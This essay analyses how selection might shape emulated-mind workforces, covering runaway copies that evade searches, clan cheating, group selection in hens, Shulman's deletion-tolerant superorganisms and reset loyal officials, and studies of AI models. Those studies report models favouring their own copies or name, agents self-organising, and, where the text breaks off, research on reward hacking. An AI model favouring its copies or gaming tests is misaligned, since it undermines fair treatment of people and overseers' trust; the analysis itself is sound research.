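According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose there are 100,000 runaway ems, of whom 1,000 are unusually good at hiding. Each police search finds 90% of the ordinary ones and half of the good hiders. After three searches, 99 ordinary runaways and 125 good hiders remain. The searches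 have removed more than 99% of the runaways, but most of those left are hard to find, and they can copy themselves again.

A small illegal population could grow large. If 1% of ems are illegal copies and their number grows 2% faster than that of legal copies in each round, they will make up half the population after about 230 rounds. In practice, illegal copies would need a great deal of hardware and electricity, which are hard to hide. Boudry is probably right that the contest would go on for a long time without a clear winner. Even so, selection for ruthlessness seems most likely among stolen and runaway copies, and Boudry and Friederich concede this case.

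### Do ruthless people get ahead at work?

Owners and lenders would probably make most of the copies, and they would choose people who had already succeeded. If ruthless people are more successful, owners would copy them more often at first, even if those owners don't want ruthlessness.

Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) tested this in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*. In two studies, they measured university students' personalities before their careers began, then measured their power at work about 14 years later. Measuring personality first matters because power might itself make people selfish. Extraverted people had gained more power than others, but disagreeable people had not, even in organisations with a harsh culture.

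The researchers also found that disagreeable people were more aggressive and domineering at work, which was associated with having more power. But they were also less generous and helpful, which was associated with having less. The two effects roughly cancelled out. An employer could still copy someone who is both forceful and generous, and such a person might be trustworthy.

The study measured ordinary disagreeableness, and a rarer, more extreme trait might have different effects. Psychologists use questionnaires to measure psychopathic tendencies, such as callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of fear, in people without a clinical diagnosis. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined results from 92 samples. People with stronger psychopathic tendencies were very slightly more likely to become leaders, with a correlation of about 0.07, and very slightly less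 effective once they led, with a correlation of about −0.04. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) covered 245 samples and almost 44,000 people. People with stronger psychopathic tendencies performed slightly worse at their jobs, with a correlation of about −0.10.

These correlations are tiny, but strong selection would magnify their effect, as it would for conscientiousness. If employers again choose the thousand best of eight billion people as founders, the founders' average psychopathic tendencies would depend on how employers judge who is best.

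| What employers choose by | Correlation with psychopathic tendencies | Average founder's percentile for those tendencies |
|---|---|---|
| Success in becoming a leader | 0.07 | 64th |
| Effectiveness as a leader | −0.04 | 42nd |
| Job performance | −0.10 | 30th |

So employers who chose whom to copy by rank would get a workforce somewhat more callous than the public, while those who chose by results would get a less callous one. Copying makes it easier to choose by results, because an employer can run a trial copy and judge its work instead of relying on the person's reputation or interview.

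In these studies, too, undetected cheats may pass as excellent workers. Averages also reveal little about the most extreme people, which matters because a few founders could supply much of the workforce. Still, the research is evidence against the idea that ruthlessness generally leads to success. Ruthlessness brings no clear advantage in offices where people work with the same colleagues for years and remember how they behaved.

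### When cheating pays

Ems might not have colleagues of that kind. A spur who works for an hour and then ends will never meet her customer again, and can't be punished for anything discovered the next day. Cheating benefits the cheater most when the customer can't tell who did the work, won't be back and can't easily check it. Parts of an em economy could be like this. Suppose a firm buys an hour of legal advice from whichever copy is cheapest. If the firm discovers five years later that the advice was bad, it may not know which clan the advice came from.

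Clans could make cheating much more expensive if customers knew which clan each worker belonged to. Customers could then do what Hanson suggested for lenders, and refuse to deal with a whole clan after one copy cheats. Let *g* now be the gain to a copy from cheating one customer, *p* the chance of discovery, *V* the value of one copy's future business, and *N* the number of copies in the clan. A worker who has only her own reputation to lose gains by cheating if *g* > *pV*. If discovery would ruin the whole clan, cheating benefits the clan only if

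*g* > *pNV*.

Suppose a worker can gain $500 by cheating a customer, with a 1% chance of discovery, and that discovery would end future business worth $1,000 for every copy in the worker's clan. A worker with no copies risks an expected loss of only $10, so cheating pays. For a clan of ten million, the expected loss is $100 million. The clan would therefore have strong reason to choose honest members, watch them and report the occasional cheat before a customer did.

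This protection depends on customers leaving a whole clan when one member cheats. They are unlikely to abandon ten million lawyers because one stole $500, and doing so might be foolish, since any group that large will contain a few thieves. If customers instead compare how often each clan's members cheat, one more theft hardly changes the figure, and the copy who keeps the money has little to fear from them. The clan would then have to punish its own members. It would also need a way to prove which copies are its own, because a thief who steals a trusted lawyer's file could use her good name to cheat people until customers stopped trusting it.

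A clan of ten million copies might also decide to cheat everybody at once. It would take $5 billion, but it would almost certainly be discovered and lose $10 billion in future business, so it would do better to stay honest. If a more productive clan were about to take its jobs, however, its future business might be worth only $300 a copy, or $3 billion in all, and betrayal would pay. Customers could not predict this from the clan's long record of honesty, because the clan had good reason to be honest until then. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a clan could lose its lead quickly.

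Cheating some of the time can also spread risk. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes a model in which each lineage of AI systems inherits a probability of acting in line with human wishes rather than pursuing its own course. The members of a lineage act independently, so the lineage can hedge between the two behaviours, and selection favours different behaviour depending on how humans respond. A clan of ems could hedge in the same way if people punished only the individual copies they caught, but not if they punished the whole clan, because the honest copies would then suffer along with the cheats.

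Others might be able to check an agent's character directly instead of relying on its reputation. A reader commenting on *AI and Evolution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that unselfish AI systems could read one another's code and refuse to deal with selfish ones. An em's file would be much harder to read, and researchers might be able to copy an em exactly and still not know whether she was honest. They could put trial copies in tempting situations and watch what they did, but a clever swindler might suspect a test and behave honestly.

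Reputation also protects only people whose business is worth having. A clan has little to lose by mistreating someone who was never going to hire it, such as a poor pensioner or the residents of a town downstream from its factory. As ems took over most work, more ordinary humans could be in that position. Those with savings or land would still be worth treating well, but the rest would depend on the courts or on the consciences of the people employers had chosen to copy.

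## What changes when teams or whole clans are selected together?

An employer who copies individual workers has to judge how much each one contributed to a result, while an employer who copies a whole team only needs to know how the team did. Hanson expects firms to copy whole teams most of the time. In jobs that need huge numbers of similar workers, he thinks team members would start together, retire or end together, almost never split up, and socialise mostly with one another. Copying teams could change which personalities spread, because a worker who gains at her colleagues' expense improves her own results but damages the team's.

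### The lawyer who takes the best clients

Suppose lawyers work in teams of five, and each normally brings in $10,000 a month. Carla takes the best clients and hides useful information from her colleagues. She brings in $14,000 and the other four bring in $8,000 each, so the team's total falls from $50,000 to $46,000. A firm that copies the highest earner will copy Carla. If it continues until every team consists of five Carlas, each gains $4,000 from her tricks, loses $2,000 to each of her four colleagues, and brings in $6,000. Each team then earns $30,000, although the firm picked the top earner every time. A firm that copied the highest-earning team would have picked one without a Carla.

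Animal breeders face the same problem, and Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, review the mathematics. Let *d* be an individual's effect on her own output, *s* her effect on the output of each colleague, and *n* the size of the group. Her total effect is

*d* + (*n* − 1)*s*.

For Carla, in thousands of dollars, this is 4 + 4 × (−2) = −4. When group members are unrelated, choosing the best individuals lowers average output if

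Var(*d*) + (*n* − 1)Cov(*d*, *s*) < 0.

The variance in people's effects on their own output is never negative, so total output falls only if those who do well for themselves tend to harm others. In a group of nine, it falls if the covariance between people's effects on their own output and on each colleague's is even slightly below minus one eighth of that variance, though the harm to each colleague probably shrinks as groups grow.

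If the group consists of clones, selecting the best individuals always raises output, because whatever a clone does to her colleagues, they also do to her. An employer could therefore find out how Carla affects her colleagues by testing a team of five Carlas. But she might treat her copies better than strangers, which would make her look like a better colleague than she is.

### Muir's hens

Hens in crowded cages peck one another, sometimes to death. In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began breeding White Leghorns to see whether selecting whole groups could stop this. He housed hens from the same father together, nine to a cage, and kept or rejected each family as a group (Muir, 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). He also kept an unselected line for comparison, with each bird in its own cage.

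Yearly mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens living alone. Average survival rose from 169 days a year to 348, and the number of eggs for each hen originally placed in a cage rose from 91 to 237. Most of the increase in eggs came from longer survival, since the laying rate rose only from 52 eggs per hundred hen-days to 68. Muir was most surprised by the speed of the change, since most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation.

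The unselected hens in this comparison lived alone, so changes in housing or care over the years could explain part of the improvement. Cannibalism is very sensitive to conditions, and Ellen and colleagues report a 20% difference in survival between hens of the same generation at two locations. In a companion paper of the same title, Craig and Muir (1996) compared the selected hens with unselected and commercial ones, both in single cages and in cages of twelve. In the shared cages, the selected hens had significantly better plumage, which suggests that breeding had changed how they treated one another.

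Muir later used Japanese quail to make a comparison missing from his work with hens, where he had not bred a line from the best individuals. He bred one line of quail from birds chosen only for genes that increased their own weight, and another from birds chosen for their effect on cage-mates as well. According to the summary in *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, after 23 cycles the first line was no heavier and more of its birds died, while the second had gained weight. In a further experiment, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) found that weight rose ten times as fast when the birds lived with relatives as when they lived in random groups (*Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*).

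Results on commercial farms have been less dramatic. Ellen and colleagues spent six generations trying to breed hens that survived longer, choosing parents by how long their relatives survived in shared cages. Hens from the high-survival line lived 26 to 29 days longer than those from the low-survival line. They lived 13 days longer than unselected hens in one generation, 12 days less in another and 19 days longer in a third. The breeders had to choose parents before they knew much about how long the relatives would live, so selection was weak.

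### From cages to offices

Group selection should work better on copied teams than on families of hens. In animals, it is efficient only when the members of a group are related, because a chick inherits nothing from its parents' unrelated cage-mates. Copying a team keeps every member, along with their habits and friendships, so group selection can work even on a team of five lawyers from five different clans.

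Ems also differ from hens in knowing that someone is judging them, so a team of lawyers could exaggerate its results, blame another department for its failures or sabotage a rival team. And a group can be peaceful for more than one reason. Whether a hen dies by cannibalism depends on her own genes as well as her attacker's, so breeding may favour hens that attract fewer attacks as well as hens that attack less. Likewise, a successful team of ems might contain honest people, or people who put up with a bully.

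It is also uncertain how often people like Carla do better than their colleagues. Mink that bite more also get bitten more, so breeding from the individuals with the fewest bite marks should reduce biting without selecting groups. Anderson and colleagues found that selfish and combative office workers gain no more power than others. Team copying would matter most in workplaces where people can improve their individual results by harming colleagues.

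The biggest gap in the analogy is that Muir's hens could harm only their cage-mates. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about how a peaceful group treats outsiders, which for an em team would include its customers.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Team members may cooperate and still fear for their own lives, but Carl Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that competition would favour ems without that fear. He defined a superorganism as a group of related ems who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

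If ems don't resist deletion, a firm can start every short task with a fresh copy of an em at her best and delete the copy afterward, as in Alexander's example of the rested surgeon. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, the firm could have a copy study the material first, save her again, and start fresh copies from that save to do each part.

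He expected even larger gains from testing training methods on a mass scale. A clan could teach a million copies by different methods, test them all, keep the best as the starting point for the next round and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate drugs or brain surgery, although most such changes would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. Training gains compound, so ten rounds that each raised output by 10% would multiply it by about 2.6. Some methods might work only on the clan's own brain, so rivals could not simply adopt them.

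Employers can also use deletion to keep a worker's motives fixed. The employer tests copies of a saved em in staged situations and examines their software for signs of disloyalty. If the em passes, the employer runs fresh copies from the same saved state and deletes each one before experience can change its values. If each copy of a security guard works for eight hours, no guard on duty has more than eight hours of experience beyond that saved state.

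The guard would forget everything she had learned on her shift. She could leave notes for her successor, but the notes might contain a bribe or a clever argument for treason, and an argument that persuaded one copy would probably persuade the next. Whenever the job changed, the employer would have to train a new version and test it again. Tests could also miss a flaw, which every guard would then share. One reason for optimism about tests, Hanson adds, is that ems might agree to enter simulations they can't tell from reality. An em who found herself unexpectedly alone with a fortune would suspect a simulation and behave well.

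### How they would take over the market

Shulman combined these advantages with Hanson's prediction of very low wages. Suppose an ordinary em earns $100 a year and must spend nearly all of it renting a computer. If a superorganism can earn $120 with the same computer, it can offer $110 in rent. The ordinary em can't match that and loses the computer. Even a modest advantage would let superorganisms displace most ems who fear for themselves, unless the law prevented it. A country with such a law might fall behind its rivals within weeks.

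Superorganisms would also find it easier to profit from improvements. If a company trains an exceptional engineer and sells copies of her, buyers will be tempted to make more copies without paying. If the engineer copies herself as often as she can, she drives down her own wage and the company can't recover its costs. Copies that shared the company's aims would limit their numbers without a court forcing them to.

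### Who would agree to end?

Shulman thought that founders with different philosophies could accept deletion. Those who agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that what matters in survival is the continuation of memories and character might regard deletion as the loss of a day's memories. Others might see it as death but accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. Shulman suggested that a soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life. Someone who cared only about the overall outcome might agree to make way for a more useful em.

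Shulman cited a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman recognised that this case is easier to accept than an em's deletion. The rebuilt traveller remembers everything up to the last moment, whereas a deleted em's surviving copies know nothing of what happened to her after they separated. But selection needs only a few founders who accept deletion, and training could strengthen that attitude. Shulman noted that even an em who cared only about her own future copies would want them to care about one another. If she values two of them equally, she will prefer that neither harms the other to save herself.

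These motives would affect outsiders differently. Someone who doesn't mind losing a day's memories may have ordinary morals, but a person willing to die a hundred million times for a cause might also be willing to kill for it.

### War, tyranny and treaties

Shulman imagined two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first. The victim could still kill 90% of the attacker's population in retaliation. A 90% chance of death would strongly deter people who fear for themselves. A superorganism could replace its dead from backups once it had built new computers, so Shulman thought it would regard the loss as no worse than everyday deletion.

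Losing copies to a bomb is worse than everyday deletion, because the bomb also destroys the computer that could have run the next copy. A group cut to a tenth of its size needs about 3.3 doublings to grow back. That takes about ten weeks if the economy doubles every three weeks, and longer if the attack has ruined the factories and power stations. Hanson thinks ems would fear the destruction of war even if they didn't fear death. Still, ten weeks of rebuilding is a much weaker deterrent than a 90% chance of dying.

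Shulman argued that a ruler could fill an army, a police force and a civil service with billions of copies of one loyal person, and reset them regularly so that they never came to doubt the regime. There could be as many of these officials as there were other residents. He concluded that such a government could enforce a liberal democratic constitution, or it could be a totalitarian state that nobody could ever overthrow.

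The same technique could make treaties easier to enforce. Two superorganisms that distrust each other but want to ban a dangerous weapon could form inspection teams with members from both, and run them on open-source software that prevents tampering. Each inspector would see everything the others saw and could raise the alarm alone. To keep either side from using the teams to steal secrets, they could send only public messages too short to carry hidden information, and would return to an earlier saved state after each inspection. Shulman thought such agreements might eventually unite many superorganisms under a global authority, which could limit reckless experiments on minds. Because competition might change ems' values before then, he advised choosing and testing the first ems for benevolence.

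### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a 2011 post on Overcoming Bias. He argued that loyalty and shared values are strong in small groups but weaker in large ones. Members of a nation usually agree less than members of a team, even though nations would gain a great deal from agreement, especially in war. He took this as a sign that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. This is weaker evidence about copies than about people, because copies start with the same values. But copies would adapt to their different jobs, and their values might change along with their skills.

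Resetting everyone to one saved state would prevent this, but Hanson thought it would greatly reduce innovation. If one copy learns surgery and another learns tax law, there may be no way to merge their knowledge into one mind. An em who is good at the average task may be much worse than a specialist at each task. Shulman's method therefore suits guards, inspectors and workers on short repetitive jobs better than people who must keep learning.

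Hanson also thought ordinary contracts would provide most of the benefits. Before making a copy, an em could agree that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. This would favour people who accept such terms calmly, whether or not they were devoted to a clan. Ems would need property rights anyway to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules within a clan would cost little more.

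A reader's comment below the post adds that shared values are not enough to make a superorganism. Copies who all believe that the individual comes first will still fight each other over the last computer. A superorganism's members must all value the same group, and copying a selfish person doesn't produce such members.

Hanson accepted that copies with the same training would find it somewhat easier to cooperate, but he saw no reason for that advantage to extend to a whole civilisation. Shulman's argument is convincing for the spread of people who don't mind ending after a short task, but much less so for people devoted to one enormous group.

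### Do AI models favour their own copies?

AI models already run as many copies at once, so researchers can test whether the copies favour one another. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* mentions a 2026 incident in which about 700 of 1,200 separately launched agents organised themselves on a shared message board. Some appeared to sacrifice their own chance of success to help the group. Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that this could be loyalty, or simply an easy way for similar agents with the same goal to coordinate.

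Researchers tested three models in a fictional world where each model had to earn credits to pay for its upkeep. In one test, a model could take a single credit and survive, or take nothing and shut down so that another model would receive 10,000 credits. GPT 5.6 Sol usually shut down for a model described as its "continuation", but almost never for one described as its "fork". The descriptions were otherwise identical, and in both cases the other model had the same weights and memory. Claude Fable 5.1 showed little favouritism, because it shut down for almost any model. But when the researchers said that rewards would depend on average credits over many runs, it valued credits earned by its copies more than those earned by other models. It also became more willing to let its copies shut down for credits, much as a superorganism would. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' choices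 in such tests depend heavily on the wording.

Other experiments also suggest that models respond to the label they see. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match model names with good and bad words. On its public website, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Claude's in 90% of answers. Through the programming interface, where it couldn't identify which model it was, it did so in 51%. The figure rose to 91% when the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT, and fell below 1% when they told it that it was Claude. This helps interpret *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), which reports that models screening job applicants can favour résumés they wrote themselves. A model might do this because it prefers its own writing style, without any loyalty to itself, but style can't explain a preference that changes with the name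 the model is given.

Labels can also divide a group. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had 9 to 25 agents from several model families choose a leader or vote members out, with no reward for favouring their own family. When agents could see the names of one another's model families, they split into factions, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The factions followed the names even when the researchers had shuffled them. Factions also formed around arbitrary colours, but disappeared without labels.

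Copies can cooperate out of self-interest rather than affection. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), nine models played a prisoner's dilemma after learning how similar the other player was. Six always betrayed players at 0% similarity and always cooperated with those at 100%. Their written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff, because they expected a similar player to make the same choice. GPT 5.4 mini betrayed even an identical player, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity but never at 100%.

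Ems would probably favour their own group more strongly than language models do, because they would have human instincts. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) compares how often people and models go along with a majority. Belonging to the same group as the majority raised that rate from 32% to 58% in an earlier study of people, but only from 13.3% to 16.7% in models. A majority from the same model family had a similar effect, but it was too small to rule out chance.

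### Honest with colleagues, dishonest with customers

Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people today trust their families or identical twins. A clan might borrow money, accept legal liability, negotiate wages and take part in politics as a unit. To protect this unity, clans would avoid making their members compete with one another. They might also discriminate against ems from less common clans.

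Hanson also thinks nepotism would be a bigger problem among clans than among families. A manager today has a few relatives who might want a job, whereas an em manager could have millions of clan-mates. He expects ems to need strong policies against nepotism. Experts would also be harder to trust, because an auditor might be checking her own copy's accounts, so he expects ems to rely less on professional experts. Hiding labels worked for AI agents, but it would be much harder for ems, because two copies of one person could recognise each other from a joke or a childhood memory.

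Copying teams would not prevent this kind of dishonesty, and could reward it. Suppose Dora, another lawyer, is completely fair to her colleagues but cheats her clients, which brings in an extra $2,000 a month. If clients never find out, the teams compare as follows.

| Team of five | Monthly income per lawyer | Monthly income of the team |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lawyers | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Carlas, who exploit colleagues | $6,000 | $30,000 |
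| Doras, who cheat clients | $12,000 | $60,000 |

A firm that copies its best team drops Carla and fills its offices with copies of Dora. Dora's colleagues can rely on her completely, which also makes the fraud easier to hide because none of them will report it. Selecting whole clans would have the same effect on a larger scale, except where a clan's reputation with customers gives it a reason to be honest. Group selection can therefore make ems more trustworthy to their own group but less so to everyone else.

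The larger the group that shares the gains and losses, the fewer people it can profitably cheat. If Dora's firm had to compensate her clients in full, their losses would count against her team, and cheating them would no longer help the team spread. Someone would still have to discover the fraud, ideally an auditor from another clan whose team gains nothing from Dora's success.

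## How far do copies of one person drift apart, and can selection use the difference?

Employers can't select among copies that stay identical, but an em keeps learning while she runs. Suppose two copies of Dora start work one morning with the same memories. By evening, one has got away with a lie and the other has nearly been caught in one. Experiences like these can change a copy's values or habits, and drift is any such change after copying. Once copies differ in this way, an employer can select between them by copying one more than the other.

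Copies could drift apart for three reasons. They have different experiences. They may want to be different, since being one of a million identical lawyers could be unpleasant and bad for wages. And an owner may alter them by training them, simulating drugs or editing their files.

Nobody can say how large deliberate changes would be, because that depends on what engineers learn to do. But owners could find out what works by restarting the same saved mind for each trial, as Hanson suggested. If 50 copies of Dora take a simulated stimulant and 50 do not, both groups start with the same brain, mood and night's sleep, so even a small effect would show. Evidence on the other two sources of drift comes from twins, from adults who took the same test years apart, and from mice.

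### Do identical people try to be different?

Hanson wrote in 1994 that identical twins who live together differ from each other much more than twins who grew up apart, and he inferred that a member of a million-copy clan would try even harder to stand out, including in values. He cited no study, but in Quillette's *A Striking Similarity* (2018), the twin researcher Juel-Nielsen recalls that James Shields had found separated twins more alike in personality than twins who grew up together.

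Later research does not support this. In *Personality Similarity in Twins Reared Apart and Together*, Tellegen, Bouchard and colleagues (1988) gave the same questionnaire to 44 pairs of identical twins who had grown up apart and 217 pairs who had grown up together. The median correlation between twins across 11 traits was 0.49 for the separated pairs and 0.52 for the others. Separated twins were more alike in how easily they became stressed (0.61 against 0.52) but much less alike in how much they valued close company (0.29 against 0.57). With only 44 separated pairs, a gap of 0.1 could easily be chance. *Sources of human psychological differences* (1990) also reports that the two kinds of twins are about equally similar, but it draws on the same Minnesota project, so it does not independently confirm the result.

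Contact in adulthood seems, if anything, to go with similarity rather than push twins apart. *Social Contact and Sibling Similarity* (1990) found that Finnish twins who lived together longer, or kept in closer touch after parting, were more alike in some aspects of personality and lifestyle. A reply, *Does contact lead to similarity or similarity to contact?*, argues that twins who are already alike stay in touch more.

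The best hint in Hanson's favour comes from a study of small children. In *Resemblance in appearance and the equal environments assumption in twin studies*, mothers rated the personalities of their twins, who were three and a half years old on average. They tended to rate identical twins as less similar if people often mistook one for the other. The correlations were not statistically significant, and a mother who struggles to tell her children apart may pay more attention to their differences.

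So Hanson's claim about twins seems to be wrong, but his conclusion about copies might still be right. A twin seldom competes with their one double for the same job, whereas an em might compete with millions of copies and could earn more by offering something they don't. That would give her a good reason to learn an unusual branch of law, but a much weaker reason to change her morals.

### How different do twins become?

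Identical twins differ on a personality trait about 70% as much as strangers do, at least on questionnaires. If a trait has a standard deviation of 1 and two people's scores on it correlate at *r*, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − *r*)). This is 1.41 for strangers, where *r* is 0, and about 1 for identical twins, where *r* is about 0.5.

Some of that difference comes from measurement error and passing moods, which Tellegen and colleagues guessed account for 15% to 30% of the variation in scores. Removing that variation would raise the correlation between twins to between 0.6 and 0.7, and lower the standard deviation of their difference to between 0.76 and 0.91. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025) reviewed newer research in *Personality Genomics* and attribute 40% to 70% of the variation in personality to influences that people in the same home do not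 share. This category also includes error and chance, so it does not measure the effect of experience alone.

*Genetics of monozygotic twins reveals the impact of environmental sensitivity* (Assary, Coleman et al., 2025), the largest genetic study of identical twins so far, combined data on 10,896 pairs. The average correlation between twins was only 0.35 for neuroticism and 0.31 for wellbeing. For symptoms of depression it was 0.51 among children and 0.38 among adults, which suggests that twins grow apart, although most of the children and adults were different people. Some pairs also differed much more than others. Assary and colleagues looked for genes that make people more sensitive to their surroundings and found a few candidates, but could not precisely estimate the total effect of such genes. If sensitivity varies between people, some founders' copies would drift apart faster than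 others', and an employer who wanted a uniform clan could look for a less sensitive founder.

Twins probably exaggerate how quickly copies would separate. Twins have never shared a memory, and their differences have been building up since the womb, whereas two copies of a 40-year-old begin with the same habits, friends and regrets. But copies might go on to lead more different lives than most twins, who live in the same country at the same time. One copy might negotiate contracts while another guards a prison.

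### Comparing adults with their earlier selves

Retesting the same adults after several years comes closer to the case of copies, because each person starts from settled habits. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 studies. Over 6.7 years, people's earlier and later scores correlated at 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. But *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), which pooled studies published since 2005, found little increase in stability after age 25, which weakens the case for copying older founders to limit drift.

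These correlations give a rough estimate of drift. Among people who start with the same score, later scores have a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). If each copy changed independently, a clan would spread out by the same amount. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) estimates from older retest data that *r* is 0.96 after one year, which implies about 0.65 after ten. The spread would be 0.28 standard deviations after one year and 0.76 after ten. At the same rate, it would reach 0.1 standard deviations in about six weeks, or roughly an hour of calendar time for ems running at a thousand times human speed.

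Copies would not change independently, though, so the true figure is probably lower. They would age alike, and those with the same training would learn many of the same lessons. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* found that medical students' average agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations over six years. A clan of doctors might change in the same way, but an employer could not use that change to choose among them, because every copy would have it. The slow shifts that come with age would not help the employer either, for the same reason. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, put these shifts at around 0.02 standard deviations a year, using data on 166,971 people in four countries.

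The medical students also changed relative to one another. Across five traits, their first-year and sixth-year scores correlated at 0.56 on average. The correlations over the two halves of the course were 0.68 and 0.69, which multiply to only 0.47. Measurement error can explain the mismatch, because it lowers the six-year correlation once but the product twice. If it does, error accounts for about 17% of the variation in scores, and the real six-year correlation is about 0.68. So people on the same course still drifted apart a good deal. But they arrived with different genes and childhoods, so they may have reacted differently to the same course in ways that copies would not.

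### Identical mice in one enclosure

Individuals can also drift apart when their genes and surroundings are the same. Freund and colleagues showed this in 2013 with genetically identical mice in a shared enclosure. According to *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?*, differences in how the mice explored accounted for 20% of the variation in how many new neurons grew in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The review concludes that the mice's own behaviour must have made them different. A mouse that explores slightly more than its neighbours has different experiences, which may affect how it behaves the next night.

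*Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* reports that the differences between 38 mice grew over 12 weeks of tracking with radio tags. Fifteen mice kept roaming widely, and fifteen roamed less over time. The researchers left out the other eight to sharpen the contrast, so the mice did not divide neatly into two types. *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality* reports a similar gradual separation in a different enclosure, both in where mice spent their time and in how much time they spent alone.

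Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018), in *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, kept 40 identical mice in a stimulating enclosure for three months and 40 in ordinary cages. The stimulating enclosure made the mice more varied in some traits but not in others.

Roaming is very different from honesty, and these mice, unlike the copies, did not start out as trained adults with the same memories. Small differences may also reinforce themselves less in adults. Beam and Sharp (2024), in *Person-Environment Fit Underlying Personality Development in Middle and Late Adulthood*, studied Swedish twins aged 36 to 91 and found that differences within pairs mostly persisted instead of growing. Still, given the mouse results, an employer probably could not keep copies identical by giving them identical offices.

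### Keeping the best of a hundred, ten times

Selection can work even when copies drift apart only slightly. Suppose an owner runs 100 copies of a founder who is average in both productivity and trustworthiness. After a few weeks, the copies have drifted apart in each trait by 0.1 of the standard deviation among ordinary people. Suppose also that the two changes correlate at −0.2, so copies who became more productive tended to become slightly less trustworthy. The owner keeps the most productive copy, deletes the other 99, makes 100 copies of the one kept and repeats the process.

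The highest of 100 random draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average. In each cycle, the expected changes are therefore

- productivity: 2.5 × 0.1 = +0.25
- trustworthiness: −0.2 × 2.5 × 0.1 = −0.05

| Cycles | Productivity | Percentile | Trustworthiness | Percentile | Chance that trustworthiness has fallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.25 | 60th | −0.05 | 48th | 70% |
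| 5 | +1.25 | 89th | −0.25 | 40th | 87% |
| 10 | +2.5 | 99th | −0.5 | 31st | 95% |

An owner who checked after one cycle would probably notice nothing wrong, because a fall of 0.05 is tiny and three times in ten the winner is more trustworthy than before. Over ten cycles, chance variations largely cancel out, but the small average losses add up.

Drift lets the lineage become more productive than any of the people first scanned. The most productive of 1,000 founders would score about 3.24, and the descendants of this average founder would pass that after 13 cycles. Selecting repeatedly also raises productivity far more than selecting once from a larger group. Choosing once among 1,000 copies that had drifted by 0.1 would raise it by only 0.32, whereas ten rounds of choosing among 100 would raise it by 2.5.

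Deliberately altering the copies would make each step larger. If the owner trained them differently enough from one another to raise their spread from 0.1 to 0.3, each cycle would add 0.75 to productivity and take 0.15 from trustworthiness, provided the correlation stayed the same.

### When the steps would stop adding up

The example assumes that changes simply add together, that copying preserves them in full, and that neither trait has a limit. It also assumes that the owner can measure real productivity, which may be the assumption most likely to fail. A copy can finish first because she had an easy case. Suppose luck adds random variation of 0.3 standard deviations to each copy's results, three times as much as the real differences. The owner will then often pick a lucky copy, and each cycle will raise productivity by about 0.08. After ten cycles, the total change would be +0.8 in productivity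 and −0.16 in the other trait. Testing each copy on many cases could reduce the effect of luck, but it takes time and computing power.

Changes may also fade. An em who has learned to work through lunch may slip back into her founder's habits. If a tenth of the accumulated change disappeared in each cycle, ten cycles would give about +1.6 and −0.33, and the totals would never go beyond +2.5 and −0.5 however long the owner continued. There is also a limit to how productive one brain can become. Early cycles might bring easy gains, such as better note-taking, but later there might be little left to improve except by skipping checks. The correlation between the changes would then get worse as selection went on.

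Nobody has measured that correlation, and −0.2 is only an illustration. With +0.2, the same ten cycles would raise trustworthiness by half a standard deviation. Evidence that honest people tend to be good workers does not show whether the correlation is positive or negative, because it compares different people, not changes within one person. Someone who becomes more careful may get better at her job and more honest, while someone who learns which rules nobody enforces may get faster and less honest.

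Shulman's method of deleting copies before they can change would prevent the whole process, but the owner would also lose the gain in productivity.

### AI agents that start out identical

Some AI agents already begin as exact copies, and a single experience can make them behave very differently. Vaid (2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. Vaid told them not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Most of the 17 experiments used only the model GPT-5.6 Luna, so the agents in them had the same weights.

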